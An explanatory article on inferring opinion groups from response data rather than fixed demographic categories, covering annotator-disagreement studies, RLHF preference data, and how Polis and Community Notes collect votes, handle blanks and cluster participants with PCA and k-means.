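# Inferring Opinion Groups from Responses Instead of Fixing Stakeholder Categories in Advance

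## Fixed categories and groups inferred from responses

When a city consults its residents, or an AI developer collects human ratings of a chatbot's answers, it has to combine many individual responses into one result, usually by counting or averaging. Often the organiser also wants to know how different groups of people responded. It can fix the categories beforehand, as opinion polls do with age, sex, region or party, or it can collect the responses first and then look for people who answered alike. An *inferred group* is a set of people whom an analyst groups by the similarity of their responses rather than by a declared trait.

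Groups matter because an average can hide a minority that always loses. Suppose 100 people vote on ten proposals and each proposal passes with 60% support. This could happen if everyone is on the winning side six times, or if the same 60 people win every vote and the other 40 always lose.

Training language models on human preferences has the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which raters compare two answers, A and B, and a model fits one score r for each answer so that the probability of preferring A equals σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If 60% of raters choose A, the fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. The gap is the same whether every rater leans mildly towards A or 60 of 100 raters insist on A and the other 40 insist on B.

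To guard against this, an organiser can, for instance, require majority support within every group or choose the option that leaves the worst-off group least unhappy. But the organiser needs a list of groups to apply any such rule, and a different list can give a different winner.

### The case for declared categories, and its difficulties

People generally know their own category before anyone asks them about policy, and they can object if an official puts them in the wrong one. This makes accountability possible, because rural residents can hold a mayor to a promise made to rural residents. Nobody can easily do that for "cluster 2", whose membership may change with next week's data. Declared categories are also tied to law and to past injustice. Discrimination law in many countries names sex, race and religion, and a court hearing a complaint of unequal treatment needs to know whether women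 fared worse than men, regardless of how those women answered a survey. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra et al., 2025) favours describing people by their values rather than their demographics, but still describes demographic data as important for measuring disparities between groups and ensuring representation.

Polling also depends on categories. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) use the term "microcosm hypothesis" for its founding assumption that a small sample can represent a whole population if the sample's make-up matches the population's. Where random sampling falls short, pollsters correct the make-up with quotas or by giving more weight to people from categories with low response rates.

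The first difficulty is who chooses the categories. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, merged five datasets of annotators (people who label or rate texts) and had to translate each dataset's categories into a common scheme, with eleven values for race, including "Multiracial", "Other" and "Unknown". Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, reused three of the five datasets and dropped the categories with too few people for stable estimates, leaving only Asian, Black and White for race, and men and women for gender. There was a good statistical reason for this, but it removed Hispanic, multiracial and non-binary annotators from the analysis.

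Members of a category also disagree with each other. Occhipinti and colleagues give an example in which four men and four women rated how offensive a Reddit comment was on a five-point scale. Two men chose "barely offensive" and two chose "somewhat offensive". Two women chose "not offensive at all", one chose "somewhat offensive" and one chose "very offensive". If the scale runs from 0 to 1 in equal steps, both groups average 0.375. The averages make men and women look the same, even though the women's average describes none of the women. The example shows how a category average can conceal disagreement, but eight raters are too few to support conclusions about men and women in general.

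### How much demographics predict

Several recent studies have measured how much knowing someone's demographics helps predict that person's judgements, mostly of offensive or hateful text. In most of them it helps only a little, which suggests that declared categories do not capture the main lines of disagreement.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, used three datasets in which many annotators had judged the same texts. They split each judgement into a part common to everybody, a part that goes with the annotator's demographics, and a personal remainder:

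judgement = baseline + demographic deviation + remainder

No single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels given to the same text, and in two of the three datasets the maximum was 1.7% and 2.6%. Pairs of annotators from the same demographic group agreed hardly more often than pairs from different groups. The largest gap was 3.1 percentage points, and overall agreement ranged from 63% to 71%. The researchers also asked language models to predict individual labels and scored them by F1, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1. The prompted models averaged 0.410 without demographics, 0.414 with the annotator's profile, and 0.426 when the prompt also made them reason about the profile. Models that the researchers trained for the task scored 0.357 without demographics and slightly lower with them (0.355 and 0.351).

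In the same study, profiles helped when Wang and colleagues averaged predictions over all the annotators of a text, reducing the prompted models' mean squared error from 0.191 to 0.132. They explain that in an average over n people the personal remainders largely cancel, leaving an error of σ²/n (where σ² is the variance of one person's remainder), while the systematic part stays. Some of the gain probably has another source, since models without profiles tended to greatly overestimate consensus. Still, the finding suggests that declared categories can help to describe how a population or a section of it leans, though they reveal little about where any one member stands.

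Orlikowski and colleagues used a different design and reached a more negative conclusion about demographics. They fine-tuned a language model, Llama 3 8B, on five datasets containing 147,297 annotations by 2,614 people. They compared training on the text alone, on the text plus the annotator's age, gender, race and education, and on the text plus an arbitrary ID number for the annotator. On new texts by annotators included in the training data, demographics gave a small improvement and the ID number a much larger one. Adding demographics to the ID gave no further improvement. For annotators not in the training data, demographics gave almost no improvement. The small improvement in the first test came mainly from people whose combination of attributes was unique in the data, so their profile identified them individually. For common profiles, such as the 16 white women aged 18 to 24 with a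 college degree in one dataset, there was no consistent gain.

*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) does find that demographics help predict individual labels. It combined many attributes, including political ideology, sexuality and, depending on the dataset, parenthood or the importance of religion. The best model reached an F1 of 0.725 on individual hate-speech labels, against 0.608 for a model that learned each annotator's habits without demographics. On toxicity, the scores were 0.645 and 0.543. Zhang and Çöltekin attribute earlier null results to models that needed more labels per annotator than the datasets supplied, which may be right. But they divided their data by text, so almost every annotator in the hate-speech test set had also labelled texts in the training set. Because a long list of attributes comes close to identifying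 a person, their test cannot separate a real demographic pattern from the name-tag effect, in which the model uses the attributes to recognise individual annotators. Political ideology also fits poorly among the attributes, since it is already a summary of opinions.

Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, partly reconcile these results for hate speech. They find that demographic information helps mainly when the training data are plentiful and show fairly little disagreement, the test texts are contentious, and the same demographic groups appear in both the training and test data.

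A person's earlier answers are a better guide than their demographics. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) tested how well Reddit users' statements about themselves predicted their verdicts. Demographic statements were the most predictive type, but five similar comments by the same person worked better.

Sorensen and colleagues compare fixed and inferred groups most directly. They had a language model write a short description of each rater's values from some of that rater's answers. They then chose the two, four or eight descriptions, out of 100, that together best predicted everyone's ratings, and grouped raters by which description fit them best. On DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, two inferred groups kept 60% of the usable information about raters and predicted ratings better than grouping by country.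 On OpinionQA, a survey of American political opinion, two inferred groups kept 51%, and four did better than grouping by declared ideology.

In OpinionQA, one inferred cluster consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the procedure never used those labels. In DICES, the clusters cut almost evenly across every demographic category and seemed to reflect tolerance for harsh language. So inferred groups sometimes match a declared category and sometimes reveal a division that no declared category captures. The comparison between the two approaches was not quite even, because the procedure needs some of a person's answers before it can place that person, whereas a declared category is available for someone who has answered nothing.

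Using a category label in place of its members' answers can make predictions less accurate. Occhipinti and colleagues asked 23 language models to judge texts as a member of a given demographic group would. Naming the group moved the predictions towards the real judgements of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness.

### A division that the categories miss

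In this example, 100 people, 50 urban and 50 rural, vote on four proposals. A *response matrix* is a table with one row per person and one column per item, meaning anything people respond to. Each cell holds the person's answer to that item, or is blank if they gave none. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) uses 1 for approval, 0 for disapproval and a star for "unknown". In the matrix below, everyone answered every item, and each of the first four lines stands for 25 identical rows.

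| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 | Proposal 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 urban residents, bloc A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 25 rural residents, bloc A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 25 urban residents, bloc B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 25 rural residents, bloc B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Approval among urban residents | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Approval among rural residents | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The electorate consists of two blocs. Members of the same bloc agree on all four proposals, and members of different blocs agree on none. Two urban residents drawn at random agree 49% of the time, and an urban and a rural resident agree 50% of the time, so knowing where two people live is almost no help in predicting whether they agree. An official who sees only the last two lines will miss the blocs and report that town and country agree and that opinion is evenly balanced.

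If bloc A grows to 52 people, 26 urban and 26 rural, every proposal it likes has 52% support in both town and country. A rule requiring a majority in both places, perhaps introduced to protect minorities, then passes everything A wants and nothing B wants.

The example is extreme, and it also shows how easy it is to see blocs that mean little. If the table contained only Proposal 1, the voters would still split perfectly into two camps, as voters do on any yes-or-no question. A split suggests a lasting division only if it recurs across several items.

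### Three ways to describe the structure

An analyst can describe the pattern in a response matrix by assigning each person wholly to one group. Polis, an online platform for public consultation, does this and calls each group an *opinion group*. Either the analyst or the software sets the number of groups, k. Here k = 2 fits exactly.

A second kind of description gives every person and every item a position on a *latent axis*, a line estimated from the responses. In the simplest version, approval is +1, disapproval is −1, and the predicted response is the person's position multiplied by the item's. Members of bloc A are at +1 and members of bloc B at −1. Proposals 1 and 3 are at +1 and the other two at −1. Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which users write and rate corrections to posts, uses a model of this kind.

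Mixture models describe the matrix by probabilities. They assume a few preference types, or *mixture components*, each with its own chance of approving each item, and give every person a probability of belonging to each type. The predicted chance that person i approves item j is then

P(i approves j) = Σ_c π_ic · p_cj

where π_ic is the probability that person i belongs to type c, and p_cj is the chance that someone of that type approves item j.

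All of these fit the 100 voters perfectly, but they differ on a newcomer who approves Proposals 1 and 2 and rejects 3 and 4, siding with each bloc twice. Whole assignment must put her in one of the two blocs or create a third for her. The axis places her at zero, but it contains no groups until someone decides where to cut it. The mixture model gives her a probability of one half for each type, which may mean that she is a blend of both types, or that she is one of them and her votes don't determine which.

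These methods predate online platforms. Latent class analysis, which the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld developed around 1950, explains questionnaire answers by a small number of unobserved types, and present-day mixture models descend from it. In the 1980s, the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal placed members of the US Congress on axes using only their recorded votes, or roll calls. Their method did not use party labels, yet its main axis largely separated the parties. Wiki surveys, which Matthew Salganik and Karen Levy described in 2015, let participants choose between pairs of ideas and add their own, so the matrix gains columns while people are still answering. Grossi groups their platform, AllOurIdeas, with Polis as systems that show different ideas to different participants. This affects the statistics because a legislator votes on most bills, whereas a participant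 in a large online consultation sees only a fraction of the items, which leaves most of the matrix blank.

### Stability, reality and legitimacy

Any of these methods will produce an answer, but whether to trust it depends on distinct issues that are easy to confuse with one another.

*Stability* means that the same people end up grouped together despite changes that should not matter, such as leaving out some items, drawing another sample of participants or using another reasonable method.

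*Reality* means the grouping describes something outside the model that produced it. Evidence could come from how people answer new questions, how they act, or whether they recognise themselves in the description. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group*, a reference page on the term as Polis uses it, states that there is no one "right way" to detect opinion groups, and distinguishes the clusters an algorithm returns from hypothetical "real world" types of opinion that might drive people's responses. *Reification* is the mistake of treating the clusters as if they were those types. People can make this mistake even when a grouping is stable. An algorithm asked to divide the heights of a thousand women into two groups will cut somewhere near the middle, and will cut near the same place for another thousand, even though the cut doesn't separate two kinds of women.

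*Legitimacy* concerns whether anyone has permission to treat the group as a party with claims, or to take its average answer as its members' voice. The conservatives whom Sorensen and colleagues recovered from OpinionQA exist outside the model, since they describe themselves as conservatives, but nobody asked them whether a cluster description may be used to represent them. Declared categories can have legitimacy even if their members don't think alike. For example, the residents of an electoral district have a representative because a public rule gave them one.

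Revel and Pénigaud argue that better statistics cannot close this gap. Polis and Community Notes replace the microcosm hypothesis with what Revel and Pénigaud call the bridging hypothesis, that a statement is representative if otherwise dissimilar people endorse it. They regard this as one design choice among several because they think no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it. In their view, a procedure can offer "reasonable representations", which respond to what people say but can still be wrong. They would use such representations to help a public understand itself, but warn against making them binding.

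## Collecting the responses: items, exposure and missing answers

A method that groups people by their answers can find only divisions that the items cover, and an item's wording matters as well as its topic. In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe an early consultation about Uber that Taiwan's vTaiwan project ran on the Polis platform. Opponents of Uber tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but they did not dispute that taxi services could improve. Both statements concern the quality of taxis, but only the first separates Uber's opponents from its supporters.

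### How repeated questions change the groups

Asking about one issue several times gives that issue more weight. Suppose three people answer one question on tax and one on parks, with +1 for yes and −1 for no.

| | Tax | Parks |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Person 2 | +1 | −1 |
| Person 3 | −1 | +1 |

A common measure of how far apart two people are is the squared distance, which adds up the squared differences between their answers:

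d²(i, k) = Σ_j (x_ij − x_kj)²

Here x_ij is person i's answer to item j. Each disagreement adds (1 − (−1))² = 4 to the distance between two people. Person 1 disagrees with Person 2 only about parks and with Person 3 only about tax, so both distances are 4 and Person 1 fits equally well with either.

Now suppose the organiser asks the tax question in three paraphrases and everyone answers consistently. Person 1 is still 4 from Person 2 but is now 12 from Person 3, so an algorithm that forms two groups will put Persons 1 and 2 together. Three paraphrases of the parks question would have put Person 1 with Person 3 instead, even though everyone's opinions are the same in both versions. Methods that fit an axis have the same weakness, because three nearly identical columns contribute three times as much variation as one.

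### Who writes the first items

On Polis, the person or organisation running a consultation (the *convener*) usually writes some "seed" statements so that the first visitors have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time, choose agree, disagree or pass, and can submit statements of their own. Polis' older documentation, *Seed Comments*, recommends seeding statements on both sides of the issue.

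The best evidence on what conveners do in practice comes from *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), an audit published in August. Gelauff searched the web for Polis data exports and obtained 271 usable consultations, which Polis calls conversations. The main analysis covers the 119 that had at least 100 voters, a single clear voting period and no serious data problems. They contain about 6.5 million votes cast within those periods.

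The sample includes only Polis conversations whose data the conveners published and a search could find, because no public index exists. One Slovak organisation ran 22 of the 119 conversations, and a single German conversation supplied almost a third of the votes. The exports give only the final settings, so Gelauff had to infer much of the moderation from voting patterns. Some figures differ between passages (the median number of participants is 332 in one and 118 in another), and the dataset is not yet public.

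Conveners wrote a median of 23 seed statements before opening the conversation, and half of them wrote between 16 and 32. Seeds made up 17.6% of the final statements in the median conversation, but 77% in one. Seeds also drew more disagreement than participants' statements did, with disagreements making up 29.4% of votes on opening seeds and 17.0% on participants' statements. A statement that everyone endorses cannot separate participants into groups, so seeds probably influence the groups more than their number suggests. They also have the longest time to collect votes.

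### Which submissions get in

Conveners can approve each statement before it appears (strict moderation) or let statements appear at once and remove any later (permissive moderation). Gelauff could determine which setting 115 conversations used, and 59 of them were strict. Overall, conveners rejected about 45% of the roughly 37,000 statements participants submitted. In the Uber consultation, moderators and a minimum-vote rule reduced the statements from nearly 200 to 98 and the participants from almost 2,000 to 1,238.

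Gelauff took 1,212 statements that conveners had rejected after at least ten people other than the author had voted on them, and compared them with statements in the same conversation that had as many votes. The rejected statements drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement, mostly because passes were 6.7 points higher. Disagreement was not significantly higher. This suggests that conveners mostly removed unclear or irrelevant statements rather than unpopular ones. But under strict moderation a rejected statement normally gets no votes from others, so nobody can tell how participants would have divided over it.

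In *Extremism*, the Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis, advises against removing opinions merely because they seem extreme. Automatic filters can introduce unintended bias. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which civility classifiers disproportionately flagged comments in African American English and comments about encounters with racism. A consultation that used such a filter would have fewer items on which the people who wrote those comments could show that they differ from other participants.

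Duplicate statements are harder to judge. Small and colleagues note that participants become more likely to submit them as the number of statements grows. The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* advises conveners to reject duplicates, such as "We need better traffic management" and "Traffic management has been really bad". But someone who thinks the city manages traffic well but could do better would agree with the first and disagree with the second. Rejecting the second loses that person's view, while keeping both gives traffic nearly double the weight.

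On Polis, repeated statements about an issue are weak evidence that participants as a whole care about it, because only 15.8% of those in Gelauff's data submitted any statement.

Conveners can create near-duplicates too. Polis has no way to edit a statement, so correcting one means rejecting it and posting a new version. Gelauff found that 9.8% of the statements conveners added during a conversation closely resembled an earlier participant's statement, while only 0.2% resembled a later one. When a convener replaces a statement, Polis ignores the votes on the original, and anyone who voted on it and then left has no vote on the replacement.

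### Who sees what

Some platforms, such as LiquidFeedback, can show all participants the same ranked list, an approach Grossi calls global querying. Polis uses local querying, in which software picks the next statement for each person.

Mathematical results support basing that choice on earlier answers. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) examines how many individual answers an algorithm needs to choose a small, diverse set from m statements. If the algorithm must fix all its questions in advance, the number grows at least as fast as m². In Polis data, m grows roughly in proportion to the number of participants, so this is no better than asking everyone about every statement. If the algorithm can adapt its questions to earlier answers, the number grows only about as fast as m. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022)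 also prove that non-adaptive algorithms need an impractical amount of information, and they give an adaptive algorithm that represents participants fairly even when they vote on a small fraction of the statements.

Both papers are about choosing representative statements, whereas finding groups requires comparable answers from different people. Adaptive selection can make answers less comparable because the questions a person receives depend on when they arrive and how others have voted.

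Polis gives each statement a priority and picks the next one at random, with chances proportional to priority. For a statement with S responses, of which A are agreements and P are passes, the formula is

a = (A + 1)/(S + 2)

p = (P + 1)/(S + 2)

priority = [a · (1 − p) · (1 + E) · (1 + 8 · 2^(−S/5))]²

The first two lines estimate the agreement and pass rates, and both estimates start at one half. E measures how far the statement lies from the centre of the current opinion map, so statements that separate people get more exposure. The last factor gives new statements more exposure, falling from 9 before anyone has voted to 3 after ten votes.

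Suppose two statements have ten votes each, the same E and no passes. If everyone agreed with the first and disagreed with the second, their values of a are 11/12 and 1/12. The other factors are equal, so the first has 11² = 121 times the priority of the second. After 30 such votes each, the ratio is 31² = 961. For example, "The city should keep the library" and "The city should close the library" measure much the same opinion, but if the first ten voters on each all want to keep the library, Polis would be 121 times as likely to show the first statement.

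Early passes also have a large effect on priority. At equal E, a statement whose first three voters agree gets 256 times the priority of one whose first three voters pass. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* treats frequent passes as a sign of unclear or irrelevant wording, but mentions a debate about whether people also pass on expert opinions because of technical language. If they do, a statement that only specialists understand may get too little exposure to show whether specialists disagree.

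Gelauff found that Polis gave all statements equal priority, instead of applying the formula, until January 2018 and again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug. Two consultations with identical settings could therefore have collected their answers under different rules. Gelauff suggests using the bug as a natural experiment on the effects of weighted routing, but has not yet done so. In his data, 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of this comes from the routing and how much from people writing statements that are easy to agree with.

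### Agreement that authors never expressed

When participants submit a statement, Polis records them as agreeing with it and never asks them to vote on it. Gelauff tested whether they would agree by predicting each author's view from their votes on earlier statements and from how other voters' responses to those statements correlated with their responses to the new one. The method gave a usable prediction for 6,980 of 14,105 statements. For 18.5% of those 6,980, it predicted that the author would disagree with their own statement.

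That figure is not an error rate, because the predictions can be wrong. As a control, Gelauff predicted the same authors' views of the next statement by someone else that they voted on. Predicted agreement was slightly higher for authors' own statements, by 0.078 on the prediction scale (95% interval 0.052 to 0.107). This comparison covered 167 conversations rather than the 119. The assumption therefore has some support on average. Still, some people probably submit statements they oppose, perhaps to see how others react, and the matrix then contains an agreement that nobody expressed.

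### How blanks arise

Gelauff's conversations fall into two main kinds. In 48 of them, which he calls exhaustible, the list was short enough for people to finish, and the median participant answered 93% of the available statements. In 64 open-ended conversations, the median participant answered 15%. These percentages depend on an estimate of how many statements were available when each person arrived. Participants put in similar effort in their first session, with a median of 33 votes in 226 seconds in exhaustible conversations and 27 votes in the same time in open-ended ones. The number of unanswered statements therefore depends mainly on the length of the list.

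If 27 votes are 15% of the available statements, the list held about 180. Two people who each answer a random 27 of these will have only about four in common (27²/180), whereas two typical participants in an exhaustible conversation share about 30. Weighted routing increases the overlap somewhat, but when participants in an open-ended conversation are grouped, the relative position of many pairs still depends heavily on how the software handles blanks. Polis fills each one with the average vote on that statement. A convener can avoid much of this problem by keeping the list short, but then the convener decides more of what people can disagree about.

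Timing also produces blanks, because people who vote early miss every later statement unless they return. For a two-week conversation, the Computational Democracy Project's *Closing Commenting Early* suggests stopping submissions after the first week and asking everyone to come back. Few people seem to return. Gelauff could identify only 8.5% of participants as returning for a second session, though this figure may be too low because Polis recognises people by a browser cookie and counts anyone who clears it as someone new.

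Polis generally leaves anyone with fewer than seven votes out of the analysis, and a quarter of participants cast six or fewer in their first session.

A pass is different from a blank because the person saw the statement and chose not to take a side. An analyst who treats passes as blanks discards this information. *Facilitating a Polis Conversation*, a practitioner's post, lists several reasons for passing, including having mixed feelings and rejecting the statement's premise.

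### When the blank depends on the answer

Statisticians classify missing answers by their cause. In the simplest case, whether an answer is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. Suppose 100 people are evenly split on a statement and a random 60 of them answer. On average, 30 will agree and 30 will disagree, so the result is less precise but not biased.

Now suppose that supporters answer 80% of the time and opponents 40%. The organiser receives 40 agreements and 20 disagreements and concludes that two thirds of people are in favour. The organiser cannot detect the mistake from the 60 answers alone. With agreement coded as +1 and disagreement as −1, the average answer is +0.33. Filling the 40 blanks with that average would treat the people who didn't answer as mild supporters, when 30 of them are opponents and their true average is −0.5.

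In an intermediate case, the chance of a blank depends only on information the analyst has. Statisticians call such answers "missing at random", somewhat confusingly. Opinion polls rely on the assumption that their missing answers are of this kind. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that recent US election polls often have response rates below 2%, and that weighting them works only if people who answer resemble those who don't within each weighting category. The assumption fails if supporters of one candidate are more willing to respond than otherwise similar supporters of the other.

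Blanks that come from routing are easier to correct, at least in principle. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly*, any accepted statement might appear to any participant at any time. If the platform logged the probability of each showing, an analyst could count an answer to a statement that had a one-in-ten chance of being shown ten times as much as an answer to one that was certain to be shown. With priorities that differ by factors of hundreds, a few answers might get enormous weights, which could make the correction very noisy. The weighting also doesn't account for people who leave because they dislike the statements they have seen. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis's own correction for missing votes is "somewhat ad hoc" and that routing violates its assumptions.

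### Community Notes and preference datasets

Community Notes leaves the choice of items largely to the raters, and its matrix is far emptier. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) used 135 million ratings of 1.9 million notes by 1.2 million users, which fill about 0.006% of the cells. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) kept only notes with at least five ratings and raters who had rated at least five notes. The remaining 34.6 million ratings, by 406,181 people on 372,980 notes, still filled only about 0.02% of the cells.

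A missing rating may mean that the rater never saw the note, saw it but had no opinion, or chose not to rate it because it embarrassed their own side. In the last case, whether the rating is missing depends on the viewpoint that the model is trying to estimate. The published data don't show which explanation is correct. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023), a page of a third-party archive, lists a pseudonymous rater ID, a note ID and a time for each rating, but it has no entry for someone who read a note without rating it.

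People who have given few responses can also look moderate. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) explains that the standard model treats new raters as ideologically neutral until they have rated enough notes to estimate their position. These raters may include partisans who have just joined as well as people who really are neutral.

In preference datasets for language models, the developer normally assigns the comparisons, so self-selection matters less, but each annotator may judge only a few. If each person judges 10 of 1,000 answer pairs at random, two annotators have about a one in ten chance of sharing any pair. Some datasets also omit annotator identifiers. Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, for example, includes the chosen and rejected answers but not who chose them. Without identifiers, nobody can tell whether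 the same people were in the minority on two comparisons.

### What to record during collection

Gelauff could not answer many of his questions because the exports record what happened but almost never when it happened. Organisers cannot reconstruct most of this information afterwards, so they need to keep it from the start.

| Record to keep | What an analyst can then check |
|---|---|
| Each item shown to each person, with the time, even if they did not answer | Whether a blank means "never asked" or "did not answer" |
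| The probability with which the software chose that item | Whether the groups survive a correction for unequal exposure |
| The author of each item, and any earlier item it replaces or paraphrases | Whether the groups survive when paraphrases count as one item |
| The time of and reason for each rejection | Whether moderation removed one side's statements |
| A mark on every answer that the software supplied | Whether the groups change without those answers |
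| All changes to settings and software versions | Whether the rules changed during collection, as they did with the routing bug |
| A stable pseudonym for each person, and how they were invited | Whether each row is one person, and who had little chance to take part |

Pseudonyms do not fully protect privacy, since a long list of someone's answers can be enough to identify them. An organiser who does not want to publish the full log can give it to an independent auditor and publish a reduced version.

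## Sorting participants into groups: how Polis does it

Polis groups participants while people are still voting. At each update, a background program fills the blanks in the response matrix, draws a two-dimensional map of the participants, divides the map into groups and selects statements that describe each group. Small and colleagues described this procedure in 2021, and Gelauff later compared it with the source code and with the results in published exports. The software uses only the votes, not the text of the statements, so it works in any language but cannot detect when two statements make the same point.

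### Filling in the matrix

Polis codes an agreement as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. If a participant has not voted on a statement, Polis fills in the mean of the votes that statement received. Suppose ten people voted on a statement, with six agreeing, two disagreeing and two passing. The mean is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4, so everyone who did not vote gets 0.4.

The next step subtracts each statement's mean from its column. On this statement, an agreement becomes +0.6, a disagreement −1.4, a pass −0.4 and a blank 0. Someone who has not voted on it therefore counts as average. Someone who passed counts as leaning towards the opponents, because most other people agreed. On an unpopular statement, the same pass would count as leaning towards the supporters. That may be right for a person with mixed feelings, but it is wrong for one who passed because the wording was unclear.

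Grossi objects on democratic grounds to filling in missing votes, because this attributes attitudes to participants that they never expressed. In Polis, the filled-in values affect where participants appear on the map and therefore which group Polis places them in. Polis later calculates each group's agreement rates from recorded votes only.

Polis handles rejected statements differently from blanks. It sets a rejected statement's whole column to 0, according to Polis Community's *API Reference* for Red Dwarf, an independent Python version of the method. A column with the same value for everyone cannot separate participants, so this removes the statement from the map. Gelauff found that Polis does the same to "meta-statements" such as "I currently own a cat", which conveners use to learn who is taking part. Under strict moderation, Polis also sets the columns of statements that no moderator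 has reviewed yet to 0.

Small and colleagues call the seven-vote minimum for participants "somewhat arbitrary" and say they tuned it by experience. It is meant to stop people with few votes from piling up in the centre of the map. Gelauff reports that the current software also includes anyone who at some point had answered every available statement, and that it relaxes the rule in very small conversations.

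The Polis database stores agreement as −1 and disagreement as +1, and the exports reverse this, so anyone who reanalyses the data should check the signs first. Flipping every sign would not change the groups, because the distances between people stay the same, but it would reverse the description of each group.

### Drawing the map

In a conversation with 98 statements, Polis represents each participant as a point in a space of 98 dimensions, one for each statement. People can't visualize such a space, so Polis reduces it to two dimensions with *principal component analysis* (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. Polis uses these two directions as the axes of its map.

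A participant's position on an axis is a weighted sum of their votes:

position of person i = Σ_j w_j · (x_ij − m_j)

Here x_ij is the person's vote on statement j, m_j is that statement's mean, and w_j is the weight PCA gives the statement on this axis. The squares of the weights add up to 1. For the 100 urban and rural voters described earlier, the weights on the four proposals are ½, −½, ½ and −½. Everyone in bloc A is at +2 and everyone in bloc B is at −2, so one axis captures all the variation in their votes.

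Real votes are much harder to summarise with two axes. Small and colleagues report that in Taiwan's Uber consultation, the first axis captured 22% of the variation and the second 6.2%. The first separated supporters of Uber from opponents, and the second mostly reflected attitudes to regulation. The map therefore left out about 72% of the variation. Much of that is probably personal quirks, but it could also include smaller divisions. The Computational Democracy Project's *PCA* says that people are closer together on the map if they tend to agree. This is a fair rule of thumb, though two people can appear side by side and still disagree about many statements that have little weight on either axis.

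PCA ranks divisions by how much they spread participants out. With votes of +1 and −1, a statement that splits participants evenly has a variance of 1, while one that 5% reject has a variance of 0.19. Small and colleagues attribute the weak second axis in the Uber data to this effect, since most participants supported regulation. An issue on which only a small minority dissents would barely affect the map, however much people care about it.

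They also noticed on the map that the participants most opposed to regulation tended to be the most firmly for or against Uber. This pattern could be real, but PCA often bends data into an arch when one division dominates, so the map alone is weak evidence for it.

Grossi raises two objections to using PCA here. One is technical: the method was not designed for yes-or-no data. It chooses the two-dimensional plane S that minimises

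Σ_i ‖i − i_S‖²

where i is a participant's original point and i_S is the nearest point on the plane. Squared distance suits quantities that vary continuously, such as height. Applied to votes, it assumes that a pass lies exactly halfway between agreeing and disagreeing. His other objection is that the formula minimises a total. A plane can represent most participants well and a few very badly, and Grossi suggests looking for methods that guarantee everyone a fair representation on the map.

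### Moving people with few votes outwards

Since a blank counts as 0 after the means are subtracted, people who have cast few votes land near the centre whatever they think. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each participant's position by

√(C/C_p)

where C is the number of statements and C_p is the number this participant voted on. Someone who voted on all 100 statements stays in place. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 moves outward by a factor of √4 = 2, and someone who voted on only seven moves outward by a factor of 3.8.

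Scaling by the square root is a compromise between no correction and the full factor of C/C_p. If a participant leans steadily to one side, so that every vote moves them equally far along the axis, then after 25 of 100 votes they have covered a quarter of the distance they would cover by answering everything. Multiplying by C/C_p = 4 would correct this fully, but Polis multiplies by 2, which leaves them halfway there. If a participant's votes push in random directions, their typical distance from the centre grows only with the square root of the number of votes, so a factor of 2 is about right. People with steady leanings who leave early therefore still look more moderate than they are. Small and colleagues tried the full factor but found it too aggressive early in a conversation, probably because it assumes that a person's later votes will follow the pattern of the first few.

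They concede that weighted routing, which tends to begin with the statements that separate people, breaks the correction's assumption that the statements a person has answered are typical of the rest. If the 25 statements our steady participant answered account for 60% of the full distance, the correction doubles that to 120%, placing the participant further out than someone with identical opinions who answered everything. The problem should not arise in conversations from the periods when Polis gave all statements equal priority.

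A bug had the opposite effect. Small and colleagues found that the software counted rejected statements as ones the participant had voted on. Suppose a conversation has 200 statements, moderators reject 100, and a participant votes on 25 of the rest. The factor should be √(100/25) = 2, but counting the rejected statements gives √(200/125), or about 1.26, so the participant stays much nearer the centre. The cause was probably that the software replaces each rejected statement with a column of zeros, and 0 is also the code for a pass. Small and colleagues promised a fix in a later release. Until then, heavy moderation also largely switched off the correction for missing votes, most likely without the conveners knowing.

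The procedure makes no similar adjustment for statements with few votes. It fills the blanks in a statement's column with the mean of the votes cast on it, whether there were three votes or 300.

### Dividing the map

Polis then groups the points on the map with *k-means*, an algorithm that divides points into k groups. Boston University's *k-Means Clustering* traces it to work by Stuart Lloyd in 1957. It starts with k provisional centres. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of the points assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The aim is to make the following total as small as possible:

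Σ_g Σ_(x in g) ‖x − μ_g‖²

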